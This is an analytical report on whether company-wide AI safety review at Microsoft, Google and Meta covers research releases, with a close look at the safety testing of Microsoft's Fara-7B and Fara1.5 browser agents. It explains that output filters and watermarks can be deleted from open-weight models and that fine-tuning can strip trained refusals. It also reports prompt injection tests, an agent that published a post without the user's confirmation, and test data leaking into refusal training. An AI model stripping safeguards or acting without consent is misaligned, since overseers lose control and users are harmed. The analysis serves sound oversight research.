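# Does central safety review reach the models and code that research teams release at large technology firms?

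## What is central review, and why might a research release escape it?

Central review is a company-wide process for assessing an AI system's risks before release, run by people outside the team that built it. At large technology firms, it mostly handles products, such as chatbots, image generators and new features in office programs. These firms also have research groups, which mainly publish research and largely choose their own projects. "Research releases" are the papers, code, datasets, demos and sometimes whole models that these groups make public.

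A model that imitates voices is as useful to a fraudster whether a research laboratory or a product team released it. But it is less certain that anyone outside the laboratory examined the research model before its release, partly because of how central review works and partly because of how research groups work.

### How central review works: the example of Microsoft

Microsoft has described a process with the usual parts: a policy office, expert reviewers, a red team, and responsible-AI staff inside the divisions. The policy office, called the Office of Responsible AI, wrote the company's internal rulebook for AI, the Responsible AI Standard. It also decided that every AI project should undergo an impact assessment, according to *Responsible AI*, a Microsoft article about the company's IT division. A council under the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin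 Scott, oversees the program. Each division has a vice president and a lead who are responsible for the program there. "Champions" work under them, advising colleagues on the rules and reviewing their assessments.

In the IT division, a review starts when the engineering team registers its system in an internal portal. The team names the champion who should review the project and fills in a form. Certain answers, such as a plan to publish a tool outside the company, trigger extra requirements. Before launch, the team files a second, much longer document on its data, the possible harms and what it has done about them. Specialists in security, privacy and AI policy join the review if the system is generative or its use is sensitive. The whole process depends on the team registering its system, because the portal doesn't show reviewers unregistered ones.

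Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts nearly 2,500 generative AI cases between July 2025 and June 2026. Employees answer a few factual questions about their system, and software then assigns the requirements that fit its level of risk, so the scrutiny a release gets depends heavily on its own makers' answers. The company's AI Red Team, which deliberately tries to make systems behave harmfully in order to find their weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. The two periods only partly overlap and one operation might serve several releases, but most cases probably never go to the red team.

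A separate track, the Sensitive Uses program, received more than 450 cases over the same twelve months. A case qualifies if foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. These criteria suit a system with a known customer and purpose, such as software that ranks patients for treatment. They are harder to apply to a model that a laboratory posts for anyone to use, because someone must first imagine how it could be misused.

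Researchers can still have ties to central review. Microsoft Research's *Research Collection* (2020) describes Aether, a cross-company board on responsible AI with working groups that Microsoft researchers helped lead. Microsoft's pre-release case studies for 2026 also include Fara-7B, an open-weight model from its research arm. So if a research release missed the process, the main reason probably wouldn't be that the researchers didn't know about it.

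### How research groups differ from product teams

Microsoft's main research group is Microsoft Research. Igor Tsyganskiy took charge of it in March 2026 and remains the company's chief information security officer, according to GeekWire. Its core laboratories alone have over 700 researchers and engineers, according to *Doug Burger*, Microsoft's profile of their director. Meta's group is FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), which since August 2025 has been one of four teams in Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division. Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* names Rob Fergus as FAIR's leader. Google has Google Research and Google DeepMind, a laboratory it formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with its Brain team. Nvidia has Nvidia Research, and IBM has IBM Research. Amazon and Apple present their researchers' work under the names Amazon Science and Apple Machine Learning Research.

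A product team wants customers, and the company usually chooses its launch date, whereas a research group works to release results that other scientists will read and build on. One example is AI Frontiers, a laboratory of about 50 people that belonged to Microsoft Research until September 2026. On the laboratory's web page, Microsoft Research (2024) promises staff the freedom to pursue high-impact ideas and commits the group to publishing its research and contributing to open source.

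Conferences set research teams' submission deadlines each year without consulting any company's reviewers, and rival groups may publish the same idea first. The machine-learning researcher John Langford (2026) recalls in *The End of AI Frontiers* that he and others founded the laboratory because a lone researcher with a clever idea was likely to be late and unconvincing. A three-week review delays a product team by three weeks, but it can make a research team miss a conference altogether.

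Many of the people involved are not permanent staff, and some are not staff at all. Langford writes that he has often worked with interns, and an intern may leave before a review ends. Other co-authors come from universities. On the AI Frontiers page, a 2026 paper on evaluating web agents has four authors, only one of whom is linked to a Microsoft profile. Another paper on the page, about the Fara-1.5 model, has fifteen authors, fourteen of whom are linked. An outside co-author does not work under the firm's rules, may keep the code on a university's machines, and can post it from a personal account.

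A research release can also escape review because it is easy to publish. A commercial launch needs servers, billing, support staff and lawyers, so a reviewer has several chances to hear of it. A researcher publishing a model needs permission to upload to the group's account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, or on Hugging Face, its counterpart for models and datasets. The upload takes minutes and involves no other department. Even colleagues may not know about a release in advance. Langford knew of at least four separate efforts to build software for training models, and three of them kept their code where Microsoft Research as a whole could not see it.

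### What a firm can still change after release

Forms of release differ greatly in how much control a company keeps afterward. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks access to generative systems in six levels from fully closed to fully open, with hosted access in the middle and downloads near the open end. Research groups also release things other than systems, such as papers and datasets.

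| Form of release | What the firm can still do | What it can no longer reach |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Post a correction or withdraw the paper | Earlier versions on preprint servers; the method, once people have read it |
| Code | Fix later versions or delete the repository | Copies that others have made or altered |
| Dataset | Delete records or close the download page | Copies, and models that others have trained on the data |
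| Demo (a web page for trying out a system) | Filter requests or switch the page off | Outputs that visitors saved |
| Hosted service (lasting access to a model on the firm's servers) | Update the model, watch for misuse, block a user, shut the service down | Outputs, and anything users made with them |
| Open weights | Close the download page or offer a better version | Every downloaded copy, and every model that others made from one |

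With a demo or a hosted service, the model stays on the firm's machines, and users send requests and receive answers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that the developer can easily update or retire every instance of the system if a problem appears. The developer can also see what people ask for and cut off those who abuse the system. Shevlane called this arrangement structured access, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

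Open weights are a model's trained parameters, a file of numbers that anyone can download to run or change the model. A downloaded copy has no link back to the firm, so the firm cannot switch it off, patch it or see what its owner does with it. Closing the download page, as Microsoft did for the code of its speech model VibeVoice in 2025, stops downloads only from that page, and anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but to enforce it the firm would have to find the user. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, found misuse of open-weight models harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

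Safeguards do not solve this, for reasons that depend on where they are applied. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists moderation, which developers can apply at many points from training data to outputs, alongside refusals and safety training, which shape the model itself. An output filter is usually part of the surrounding code, a short program that loads the weights, passes the user's request to the model and returns the result. The filter takes up a few lines of that program, as does a step that watermarks generated audio. A user who has the files needs no knowledge of machine learning to delete those lines or write a new program without them, and the model works exactly as before.

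Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, but users can still remove them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report on open-weight AI, concludes that this makes models impossible to contain after release.

A downloaded model loses more protection than it may seem to, because developers no longer rely on any single safeguard. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy of combining protections in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards. It cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A hosted model can have all three layers, but a downloaded one reliably keeps only the protections from training, which its owner can remove by training it further.

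One common answer is to release in stages. An engineer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing the paper and general design first, then offering hosted access, and releasing the weights last, once people understand the system's safety better. This helps if someone reviews the release again at each stage. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that the risks depend on which combination of components is public, so a reviewer who approved the paper alone has not approved releasing the weights alongside it. Any review of the weights has to finish before the upload, since almost nothing it finds later can be acted on.

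### Four conditions for review to reach a release

Central review protects the public from a harmful research release only if all of these hold:

- Scope: the firm's written rules cover the release.
- Notice: reviewers learn of the release before it happens.
- Adequate test: the review examines the harms that this form of release makes possible.
- Power to stop: the release cannot go out without the reviewers' approval.

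An invented case shows how each can fail while the other three hold. Two staff researchers, an intern and two university co-authors build a speech model that can imitate anyone from a ten-second recording. They want to post the weights from their group's account before a conference deadline on Friday, along with a short script that runs the model and adds an inaudible watermark to its output.

Suppose the firm's rules apply only to "products and services". The reviewers know about the model because a researcher showed it at an internal meeting. They have a good test for voice cloning, and for any release the rules cover, the upload account stays locked until they approve it. But the team correctly marks the upload as research, so the account opens without the reviewers' approval. The model escapes review without anyone breaking a rule, because the scope of the rules excludes research.

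Now suppose the rules do cover weights. In spring the reviewers approved a demo of the same project, and that approval is still on file. In autumn the intern uploads the weights under the old project name. The account checks for an approval, finds one and allows the upload. The reviewers' test would have caught the problem, but they don't know there is anything new to test. Lack of notice is the only failure here, and it takes something like a stale approval to cause it, because a lock that held until reviewers approved this particular release would also alert them to it. Without such a lock, a simple oversight is enough. In 2024, for example, the Microsoft researchers behind the language model WizardLM-2 posted its weights before a required test.

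In a third version, the team registers the weights properly and waits for approval, but the review lacks an adequate test because the reviewers use the checks they know from chatbots and office software. They look for offensive output and measure whether the model works with different accents. They run it through the team's script, find the watermark in every recording and approve the release. Nobody deletes the watermark step and tries to imitate a colleague's voice, although anyone who downloads the model could do so within an hour.

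Finally, suppose the reviewers have three weeks' notice, the rules cover weights, and they advise the team in writing to keep the weights private. Their advice isn't binding, and the senior researcher has permission to upload. The paper looks much stronger with the weights attached, so she posts them on Friday. On Monday a vice president orders the page taken down, but strangers already have copies. If the team had put up a demo instead, the same order would have ended all further use of the model.

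## Do the companies' written rules cover research releases?

Microsoft, Google and Meta all publish rules for releasing AI. The rules rarely mention research groups, but none of the three companies exempts research as such. Microsoft's rules now cover open weights, and the company has used a research model as a public example of its review. Google's and Meta's wording is less clear about what is covered, particularly for small or specialized models.

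The rules come in two kinds. General rules apply to all or most of a company's AI and require routine steps such as an assessment form, documentation and a reviewer's approval. Frontier frameworks apply only to the most capable models and require much more, such as a decision by senior executives and tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A small research model can fall outside a frontier framework and still need review under the general rules.

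If a company's published rules don't mention research releases, that is little evidence of whether the rules cover them. Microsoft removed internal links, references and examples from the public version of its main rulebook, so employees may have guidance that outsiders don't. Below, a release is "covered" if the published text or a worked example includes it, "excluded" if the text sets a limit that it falls outside, and "not stated" otherwise. The rules may still apply to releases marked "not stated".

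### Microsoft's general rules

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, version 2 (2022), lists 17 goals and states what each applies to. Nine apply to "All AI systems". These include the impact assessment, the extra oversight of systems that could do serious harm, the rules on training data and all three goals on reliability and safety. Whether the other eight apply depends on what the system does or on whether another company policy covers it. None of the 17 scope statements exempts research.

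The public text never defines "AI system", so it is unclear which research releases the rules cover. Teams must document "each model in the AI system", which implies that a model is a component of something larger. A web demo is plainly a system, but a file of weights posted on Hugging Face without an interface might be a system or only part of one. A dataset is even harder to classify, because the goal on data covers the data a team uses to train its own system, not the data it releases.

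Much of the remaining wording is written for products. The introduction describes the Standard as an effort to define "product development requirements". Teams complete the impact assessment early, "typically when defining the product vision and requirements", and reviewers look at it before development starts. A research project seldom has a product vision, and the team may not know at the start whether it will produce anything worth releasing. A later requirement suits research better. Teams must update the assessment and have it reviewed again before the system moves to a new release stage. That would cover a move from a demo to released weights, provided the researchers consider the upload a new release stage.

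A few requirements make little sense for open weights. Teams must document how long it would take to roll back the whole system "across all endpoints" and to turn individual features off. Nobody can do either once weights have been downloaded. The Standard may have been written without open weights in mind. But the requirement could also be most useful here, since a team that has to write "we cannot roll this back" gives its reviewer a good reason to object.

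One of the conditional goals would also apply to the hypothetical voice model from the previous section. That goal covers systems that generate audio which "could falsely appear to be authentic", and it requires labels on outputs that people will use elsewhere. The team's removable watermark would probably satisfy that requirement.

The Standard lets each division choose who approves its releases. Teams need the consent of "reviewers identified according to your organization's compliance process", and the Office of Responsible AI steps in when a system meets the definition of a Sensitive Use. In Microsoft Research, the ordinary reviewers could therefore be other researchers. If tests show that a system misses its own targets for human oversight, the team consults the reviewers and writes a plan for managing the gap until it can close it, but this requirement doesn't include delaying the release.

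Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard. According to its 2026 transparency report, the new version has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and another for other firms' AI applications that it deploys. The first chapter sets separate requirements for models, platform services (tools on which customers build their own AI) and applications. Making models a separate category removes most of the doubt about bare weights. The report lists open-weight models among those underlying Microsoft's technology and names Fara-7B, the small research model that operates a computer on a user's behalf. It also covers models that Microsoft modifies, which matters because research teams often start from someone else's weights.

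Within each category, Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), a company blog post, describes "core requirements that always apply" and other requirements for particular scenarios, including frontier models, software agents and emotionally sensitive conversations. The first core requirement is that teams "know" the technology, meaning they must identify which of its capabilities or uses need further assessment.

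This is the clearest evidence at any of the three firms that the rules cover a research group's weights, and Microsoft's earlier practice also suggests that they do. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) states that pre-deployment review in 2024 included "every Phi model release". Phi is a family of small open-weight models that began in Microsoft Research. The missed test of WizardLM-2 in 2024 also supports this reading, because the test could only be required if someone at Microsoft thought the rules applied to a research team's weights.

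The examples are all generative models, though, which may reflect the scope of pre-release oversight. The 2026 report describes it as covering generative AI, plus products and features that qualify as Sensitive Uses. If a laboratory wanted to release a model that recognizes people by the way they walk, the model isn't generative, so it would reach the central reviewers only if someone noticed that it could restrict people's rights. The core requirements would still apply, but the team might be the only one checking that the model met them.

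Papers and datasets don't fit any of the three categories, and code fits only if it amounts to an application or a service. Another internal policy may cover them. The report is also vague about who can refuse an ordinary release. Central processes verify that teams have dealt with the risks, and teams submit cases "to receive guidance from experts", which doesn't necessarily mean they need the experts' permission.

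### Which models count as frontier models at Microsoft

A second document sets the stricter rules. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in its February 2026 edition, tracks five dangerous capabilities:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyberoperations
- advanced autonomy
- loss of human control over the model
- manipulation of people at scale

The process starts with screening on benchmarks for skills such as reasoning, planning and software engineering. A model that scores high enough goes on to a deeper assessment, in which evaluators try to draw out the most dangerous behavior it is capable of, including by fine-tuning it.

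A model needs the screening test if it falls under the frontier rules of a law such as the EU AI Act or California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or if Microsoft has fine-tuned it using more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

Most research models are far too small for the first rule. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of one). A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 4.2 × 10²³ operations. EU law presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, about 24 times as many.

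The fine-tuning rule is also hard to trigger with such a model. A team would have to train it on another 3.3 trillion tokens, whereas fine-tuning on 10 billion uses only a thousandth of the original computation. Read literally, however, the rule has no minimum size, so a laboratory that trained a tiny speech model for half as long again would exceed the limit. Microsoft probably doesn't intend this. The framework is meant to avoid "imposing requirements on less capable models", and when the computation behind another company's frontier model is unknown, Microsoft assumes 10²⁵ operations and applies the one-third rule to that figure. Still, a careful reviewer could argue for the literal reading.

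The previous edition was more likely to cover an unusual research model. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) required screening for any model that a team was optimizing for frontier capabilities or that Microsoft expected might have them, as well as any model pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A significant jump past the existing frontier in a single general skill, such as spatial understanding or tool use, counted. Research laboratories partly aim to produce such jumps, sometimes with small models. The 2026 edition dropped this test, and its change log describes the revision as aligning the scope with regulations. A small model that turned out to be exceptionally good at planning would now need screening only if a law covered it or the fine-tuning rule applied.

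There is a reasonable case for the change, because an outsider can check whether a model meets a legal definition. The old test depended on what people expected of their own model, and a team in a hurry might expect very little. But the legal definitions rely heavily on training computation, which is a poor guide to the abilities of a model that was trained efficiently or trained to copy a larger one.

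Microsoft states that its broader AI governance program applies to every model it develops, so a small research model outside the framework is still subject to review. However, it does not go through the framework's stricter approval process for frontier models, in which the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on a written safety case. Under the framework, Microsoft also commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot reduce enough. Microsoft has also described a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with OpenAI, that reviewed models above agreed capability thresholds before their first release. As with the framework, whether a model was covered depended on its capabilities, regardless of which group had built it.

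The framework would add little scrutiny of the voice model even if the model were enormous, because cloning a colleague's voice isn't one of the five capabilities it tracks. The closest entry covers models that help a low-skilled attacker with phishing and similar deception by automating part of the work. Microsoft rates this as medium risk, and a medium-risk model may be released under the ordinary rules. The general Standard is therefore what matters for the frauds that a small research release is most likely to make easier.

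### Google: whose launches does the forum approve?

Google's rules for models appear in one short passage of its *Progress Report* (2026), published in February. The report states that the company's model launches go to "Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases". Applications follow other routes, including centralized risk reviews by experts. "Approves" is stronger than anything in Microsoft's description of its ordinary reviews, and it suggests that the forum can also reject a release.

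The passage is enough to cover research models from Google DeepMind. The laboratory publishes a great deal of research, and the passage makes no exception for releases that have a scientific purpose or that people can download.

It is less clear whether the rule covers Google Research. On a broad reading, "our model launches" means every model launch at Google. In the report, Google writes as a whole company, promises an evaluation of risks "before launching a model or product", and describes responsible development as part of both the product and the research lifecycle. On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only frontier models and applications built with them, because the sentence just before the one about the forum introduces launch reviews "for both frontier models and applications developed using these models".

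Plenty of research falls into neither group. The foreword to the same report praises a Google Research project that forecasts floods for 700 million people. A flood-forecasting model is hardly a frontier model in the report's sense, and it isn't an application built on one. Flood forecasts are not very worrying, but a Google Research model that imitated voices would also fall into neither group.

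On the broad reading, a Google Research team would also need approval from a forum inside Google DeepMind, which is an odd arrangement, and the report doesn't describe how the team would request it. Google may well have an internal procedure for this, either through the forum or separately, but the published text doesn't settle the question, so the status of Google Research's models is "not stated".

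The forum's location matters for Google DeepMind too. A forum within the laboratory can still count as central review if its members didn't work on the model, but they are more likely than reviewers elsewhere in the company to share the laboratory's managers and its wish to publish. Google also has an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, but it advises on long-term risks and doesn't approve individual launches.

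Google's Frontier Safety Framework also sets "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model could pose severe risks in areas such as cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation if Google did nothing to reduce them. Google tested Gemini 3 against these levels before launch and published a report explaining why it judged the model safe to deploy. The test depends on the model's abilities, so calling a frontier model an experiment would not exempt it. But the framework is for frontier models, so it would not normally cover a less capable research model.

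### Meta: open research, but only at the frontier

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* comes closest to addressing research releases directly. Meta issued this second version in April 2026 to replace its 2025 Frontier AI Framework. It lists "open release" as a kind of deployment and defines it as "releasing weights externally for open research and/or development". So a research purpose doesn't exempt a model from the framework.

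The limits come from the definition of "Frontier AI", which covers only highly capable, general-purpose generative models that Meta is developing for deployment. A model must also meet at least one of two criteria. The first is computation of at least 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning. A model meets the second if Meta thinks it is reasonably likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models, or than the most advanced models anywhere, in cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, or loss of control. It also meets the second if it matches a model that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards.

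The term "general-purpose" excludes a lot of research. Suppose FAIR trained a model that only designs proteins, and it turned out to be better than any other at designing toxic ones. It would seem to meet the second criterion easily, but it isn't general-purpose, so on a strict reading the framework doesn't apply to it. The voice model is excluded for the same reason. Meta's wider governance practices may cover both models. Meta describes the framework as a complement to those practices, but the framework doesn't specify what they require of a laboratory.

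For a research model that does qualify, the requirements depend on how it will be released. Evaluators preparing for an open release must consider attackers who can retrain the model, and must train it on dangerous subjects to estimate how capable it could become. Meta also commits to updating its published safety report if a model moves from closed deployment to open release, which directly addresses the problem of stale approvals. A lightly modified version of a frontier model keeps the original's risk rating and needs protections at least as strong.

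Under the framework, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk decides whether a frontier model can be released, although another passage requires the chief AI officer to approve every deployment. Before the release decision, the relevant research or product teams review the remaining risk, and a wider group of reviewers joins them "as needed". The framework therefore mentions research teams mainly as helping to assess their own models.

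Meta's new version covers more models than the old one but is less strict about high-risk models. The earlier text covered models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", while the current one also covers models that are more capable than Meta's own in a dangerous field. According to the change log, the measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta still has to show that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate before it releases such a model. If applied strictly, this condition is demanding for open weights, because the safeguards have to survive retraining.

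Meta has applied the framework to at least one fairly small model, Muse Glimmer, which has open weights, runs on a laptop and learned partly by imitating the outputs of the larger Muse Spark. According to the technology news site Verdict, Meta evaluated it under the framework and assessed it for open-weight release across all relevant categories. The definition may not have required this, since a model that imitates a larger one rarely surpasses it, so Meta may be applying the framework more broadly than it has to. But Muse Glimmer belongs to the company's main line of models, and its evaluation doesn't show that everything FAIR uploads gets the same treatment. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the framework, presents it as a policy for the company's most advanced models.

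The framework mentions FAIR only as background, in a sentence about Meta's decade of publishing research and models. The rule most relevant to FAIR's ordinary releases is a single line about a "mandatory risk review process for new launches across the company". If a new model on FAIR's Hugging Face page counts as a launch, every such model needs a review confirming that the safeguards are in place before release. The phrase "across the company" supports this reading.

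Two details suggest that the framework doesn't cover FAIR's releases. Elsewhere it uses the phrase "research releases", which describes what FAIR does, but here it uses a different term. The next sentence describes compliance oversight "for product teams" and doesn't mention laboratories. Neither detail is decisive, because corporate policies aren't always worded so carefully. A FAIR researcher who wanted to know whether to ask for a review would have to look beyond this document.

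### The rules compared

The last column of the table is about open weights. None of these rules states who must approve papers or datasets. Even where the rules cover weights, a team could therefore publish the training data and a detailed recipe without clearly needing the same approval.

| Firm | Document and date | Deciding words on scope | Who approves | Is research named? | Open weights from a research group |
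|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Responsible AI Standard, version 2, June 2022 | "All AI systems", for nine of 17 goals | Reviewers chosen through each division's compliance process | No | Not stated, though the broad wording favors coverage |
| Microsoft | Rebuilt Standard, as described in 2026 | Models, platform services and applications, with open-weight models among the first | Not stated for ordinary releases | Only through an example, Fara-7B | Covered |
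| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2026 | Models under frontier laws, and fine-tuning that uses over a third of the original computation | Executive officers or their delegates | No | Excluded below those limits, but the Standard still applies |
| Google | Launch Review forum, as described in February 2026 | "approves model releases" | The forum, at Google DeepMind | The report mentions research lifecycles, but the passage on the forum doesn't name Google Research | Covered for Google DeepMind; not stated for Google Research |
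| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, as described in February 2026 | Severe risks from "frontier AI models" | The Launch Review forum, for model releases | No | Excluded unless it is a frontier model |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | General-purpose generative models that meet a capability or computation test | Chief AI officer or director of alignment and risk | Yes: FAIR as background, and "open research" as a purpose of release | Covered at the frontier, otherwise excluded |
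| Meta | Company-wide launch review, as described in April 2026 | "new launches across the company" | Not stated | No | Not stated |

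## What happens when a research model does go through review, and how many do?

Microsoft has published enough about one research model, Fara-7B, to show much of what a review involves. Testers looked for the harms this kind of model could cause, and the researchers trained it to refuse harmful tasks and to stop before irreversible actions. Their tests also found weaknesses, which they left users to manage. It is much harder to tell how many research models get this treatment, because Microsoft's case counts don't show how many cases come from research groups or how many releases those groups make.

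### How Microsoft sorts its cases

A review starts with a few questions that determine which requirements apply. They need to be factual because most people answering them aren't experts in AI risk. For example, "Will people outside the company be able to download the model?" has one correct answer, but a team asked "Could the model do serious harm?" can argue for the answer that suits it. Some of the questions in actual use concern the law. In 2025, Microsoft described screening questions in its central review tool that identify systems that might involve a practice banned by the EU AI Act, such as social scoring.

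Microsoft has since revised the sorting rules and added quality control, according to its 2026 transparency report. Quality control can catch wrong answers on a submitted form, but it can't detect when a team never submitted one.

Experts from Microsoft's governance teams then advise the team. Cases that could affect people's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights also go to the Sensitive Uses program. The company's examples include safety alert systems in factories and cameras in public spaces that could restrict the right to assemble.

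Over 30% of the Sensitive Uses cases between July 2025 and June 2026 involved AI agents that operate computers, or other software that acts with some autonomy. One was Copilot Cowork, which sends emails and schedules meetings for office workers. It qualified because it is agentic, meaning it can carry out tasks in several steps without a person directing each one.

### The review of Fara-7B

Fara-7B is also an agent. The user types a task, such as booking cinema tickets, and the model works from screenshots of a web browser, clicking, scrolling and typing. Microsoft Research announced the model in *Fara-7B* in November 2025 and released the weights on Hugging Face and Microsoft's own developer platform. The MIT licence lets anyone use or change the model, even commercially. With 7 billion parameters, it is small enough to run on a personal computer, which keeps users' data on their own machines.

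*Fara-7B*, the technical report by Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025), sorts the risks into three scenarios taken from OpenAI's account of its own browser agent. The user may ask for something harmful, such as buying illegal drugs. The model may make a mistake during a harmless task, such as emailing the wrong person. Or a website may mislead the model by hiding instructions in the content it reads, which is called prompt injection. The team also listed seven categories of task that the model should refuse, including illegal activities, deception, harassment and misinformation.

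This suits the model better than a standard chatbot test would have, because an agent can open accounts and post a hundred fake reviews, while a chatbot can only write them. The agent is also cheap to run. The researchers estimated an average cost of 2.5 cents per task on one common benchmark, or $250 for 10,000 tasks, compared with about 30 cents per task for agents built on GPT-4o or GPT-5.

Microsoft Research adds that the model went through "Microsoft's rigorous red teaming process", which covered harmful content, prompt injection, answers without a factual basis, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The announcement doesn't give the results or identify who approved the release. The people responsible for the company's safety testing evidently knew about the model before its release, but it is unclear whether they could have blocked it.

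It is also unclear whether the model went to Sensitive Uses review. The announcement doesn't mention the program, but the researchers' list of forbidden tasks includes automatically denying people loans and collecting personal data for stalking. These are foreseeable misuses that seem to meet the program's criteria.

Microsoft later chose Fara-7B as one of four online case studies to accompany its 2026 report. The other three cover product features, such as memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft's *Principles and approach*, the web page that lists the case studies, describes the Fara-7B study as an example of evaluation, testing and mitigation before release. The page mentions a Sensitive Uses review in its summary of the Copilot memory study but not in its summary of the Fara-7B study. This is only weak evidence that Fara-7B had no such review, because a two-sentence summary could easily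 leave it out.

### What the 82% refusal rate measured

In its best-known safety result, Fara-7B refused 81.9% of 111 harmful tasks, so it failed to refuse about 20. Awadallah and colleagues wrote them by hand, covering all seven categories. The tasks include requests for instructions on hacking a neighbor's wifi, for 100 Reddit accounts that follow a coffee chain, and for five blog posts accusing a named person of sexual harassment.

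Fara-7B still refused more of these tasks than its rivals did. OpenAI's model for computer use refused 69.3%, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, another small agent, refused 5.4%. The researchers hadn't trained Fara-7B on these tasks, but they had trained it on similar ones, which they acknowledge might have given it an advantage. On AgentHarm-Chat, a set of harmful requests that other researchers had compiled, Fara-7B refused 94.2%.

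These figures help predict how the model will respond to an ordinary person who makes a harmful request, but they are less useful for predicting what a determined person could do with it. That person could reword a refused request or, with access to the weights, retrain the model. None of the team's published tests measured how hard it would be to train the refusals away.

Fara-7B's refusals might be fairly easy to remove. Fara-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B both started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL, so the large difference in refusals must come mainly from later training. Only 3,149 of Fara-7B's 1.8 million training examples, less than 0.2%, taught it to refuse. The researchers found that adding more made the model refuse harmless questions, such as one about the best sushi restaurant in New York. If a few thousand examples can add this behavior, a similar number might be enough to remove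 it. Knowing how much effort removal takes would help a reviewer decide whether to release the weights more than knowing the 82% refusal rate.

A reviewer could still reasonably approve the release. Anyone planning to post fake reviews could already download UI-TARS, which refuses almost nothing, so the added risk depends on how much more Fara-7B would help them. On the team's own benchmark of everyday web tasks, Fara-7B completed 38.4% at about 7 cents per task, and UI-TARS completed 19.5% at about 13 cents per task. That is a real improvement for both legitimate and malicious users, but it doesn't give malicious users an entirely new ability.

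### Stopping before irreversible actions

The researchers trained Fara-7B to stop at "critical points", where it would need the user's personal data or consent before doing something binding or hard to reverse, such as paying for a flight or sending a job application. They tested this with 23 tasks on replicas of popular websites, so that no real purchases could go through.

The model stopped in time in 19 of the 23 tasks. In two of the others it marked an email as read, and in a third it liked a post, as the user had asked. Only the fourth looks serious, because the model published a post without confirmation. The result is encouraging but imprecise, since even if the 23 tasks were a random sample of real use, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of stopping in time would run from roughly 63% to 93%. Awadallah and colleagues note that the set is small and the behavior needs more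 testing.

A further test exposed the model to phishing and other traps in 13 tasks. It avoided harmful behavior in nine. In the other four, it followed links to files stored on the computer, and the browser's sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine, stopped it. The sandbox is separate from the model, so someone who downloads the weights may not use it.

This helps explain the advice that came with the model. The researchers recommend running it in a sandbox, having someone on watch who can halt it immediately, limiting which websites it can visit, and never giving it passwords. They also advise against using it in commercial or real-world applications without further testing. Microsoft Research's announcement is less cautious. It repeats the sandbox advice but also suggests automating everyday tasks such as booking travel and managing accounts, and offers a version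 ready to install on some Windows computers.

A careful user can avoid many accidents by following this advice, but the licence doesn't require anyone to follow it. The advice also doesn't prevent deliberate misuse, since a fraudster could run the model in a secure sandbox and still use it to defraud people online.

### What Microsoft published about Fara1.5

The next version was much more capable. *Fara1.5*, by Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, announced three models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the team released the weights under the same licence on July 22, 2026. On a benchmark of 300 tasks on popular websites, the 9-billion-parameter model completed 63.4%, compared with 34.1% for Fara-7B. The team also trained the new models on imitation email, calendar and marketplace sites so that they would finish tasks that need a login or have lasting effects, such as sending an email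 or booking a flight.

Mistakes by such a model can do more damage, yet its published safety results are less detailed. The announcement's safety section has no test scores, and the July update gives the licence and the download link without mentioning a separate review of the weights. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper by the same researchers, reports some results, but most without figures.

| Test | Fara-7B | Fara1.5 |
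|---|---|---|
| The 111 harmful web tasks | Refused 81.9% | Refused 100%, at all three sizes |
| Stopping before critical points | 19 of 23 tasks | "In line with Fara-7B", no figure |
| Traps and prompt injection | Avoided harm in 9 of 13 tasks | "Robust" on a different, internal set of tests, no figure |

Fara1.5's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the model was trained on variations of the 111 test tasks. To create refusal training data, the researchers had a language model rewrite the tasks with new wording and context. This was a sensible way to teach Fara1.5 to recognize a harmful request however the user phrases it, but it means the tasks no longer show how the model handles unfamiliar requests, which was the main reason for testing it on them. Some of the improvement from 82% to 100% may reflect better general judgment, and some probably reflects practice on near-copies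 of the test.

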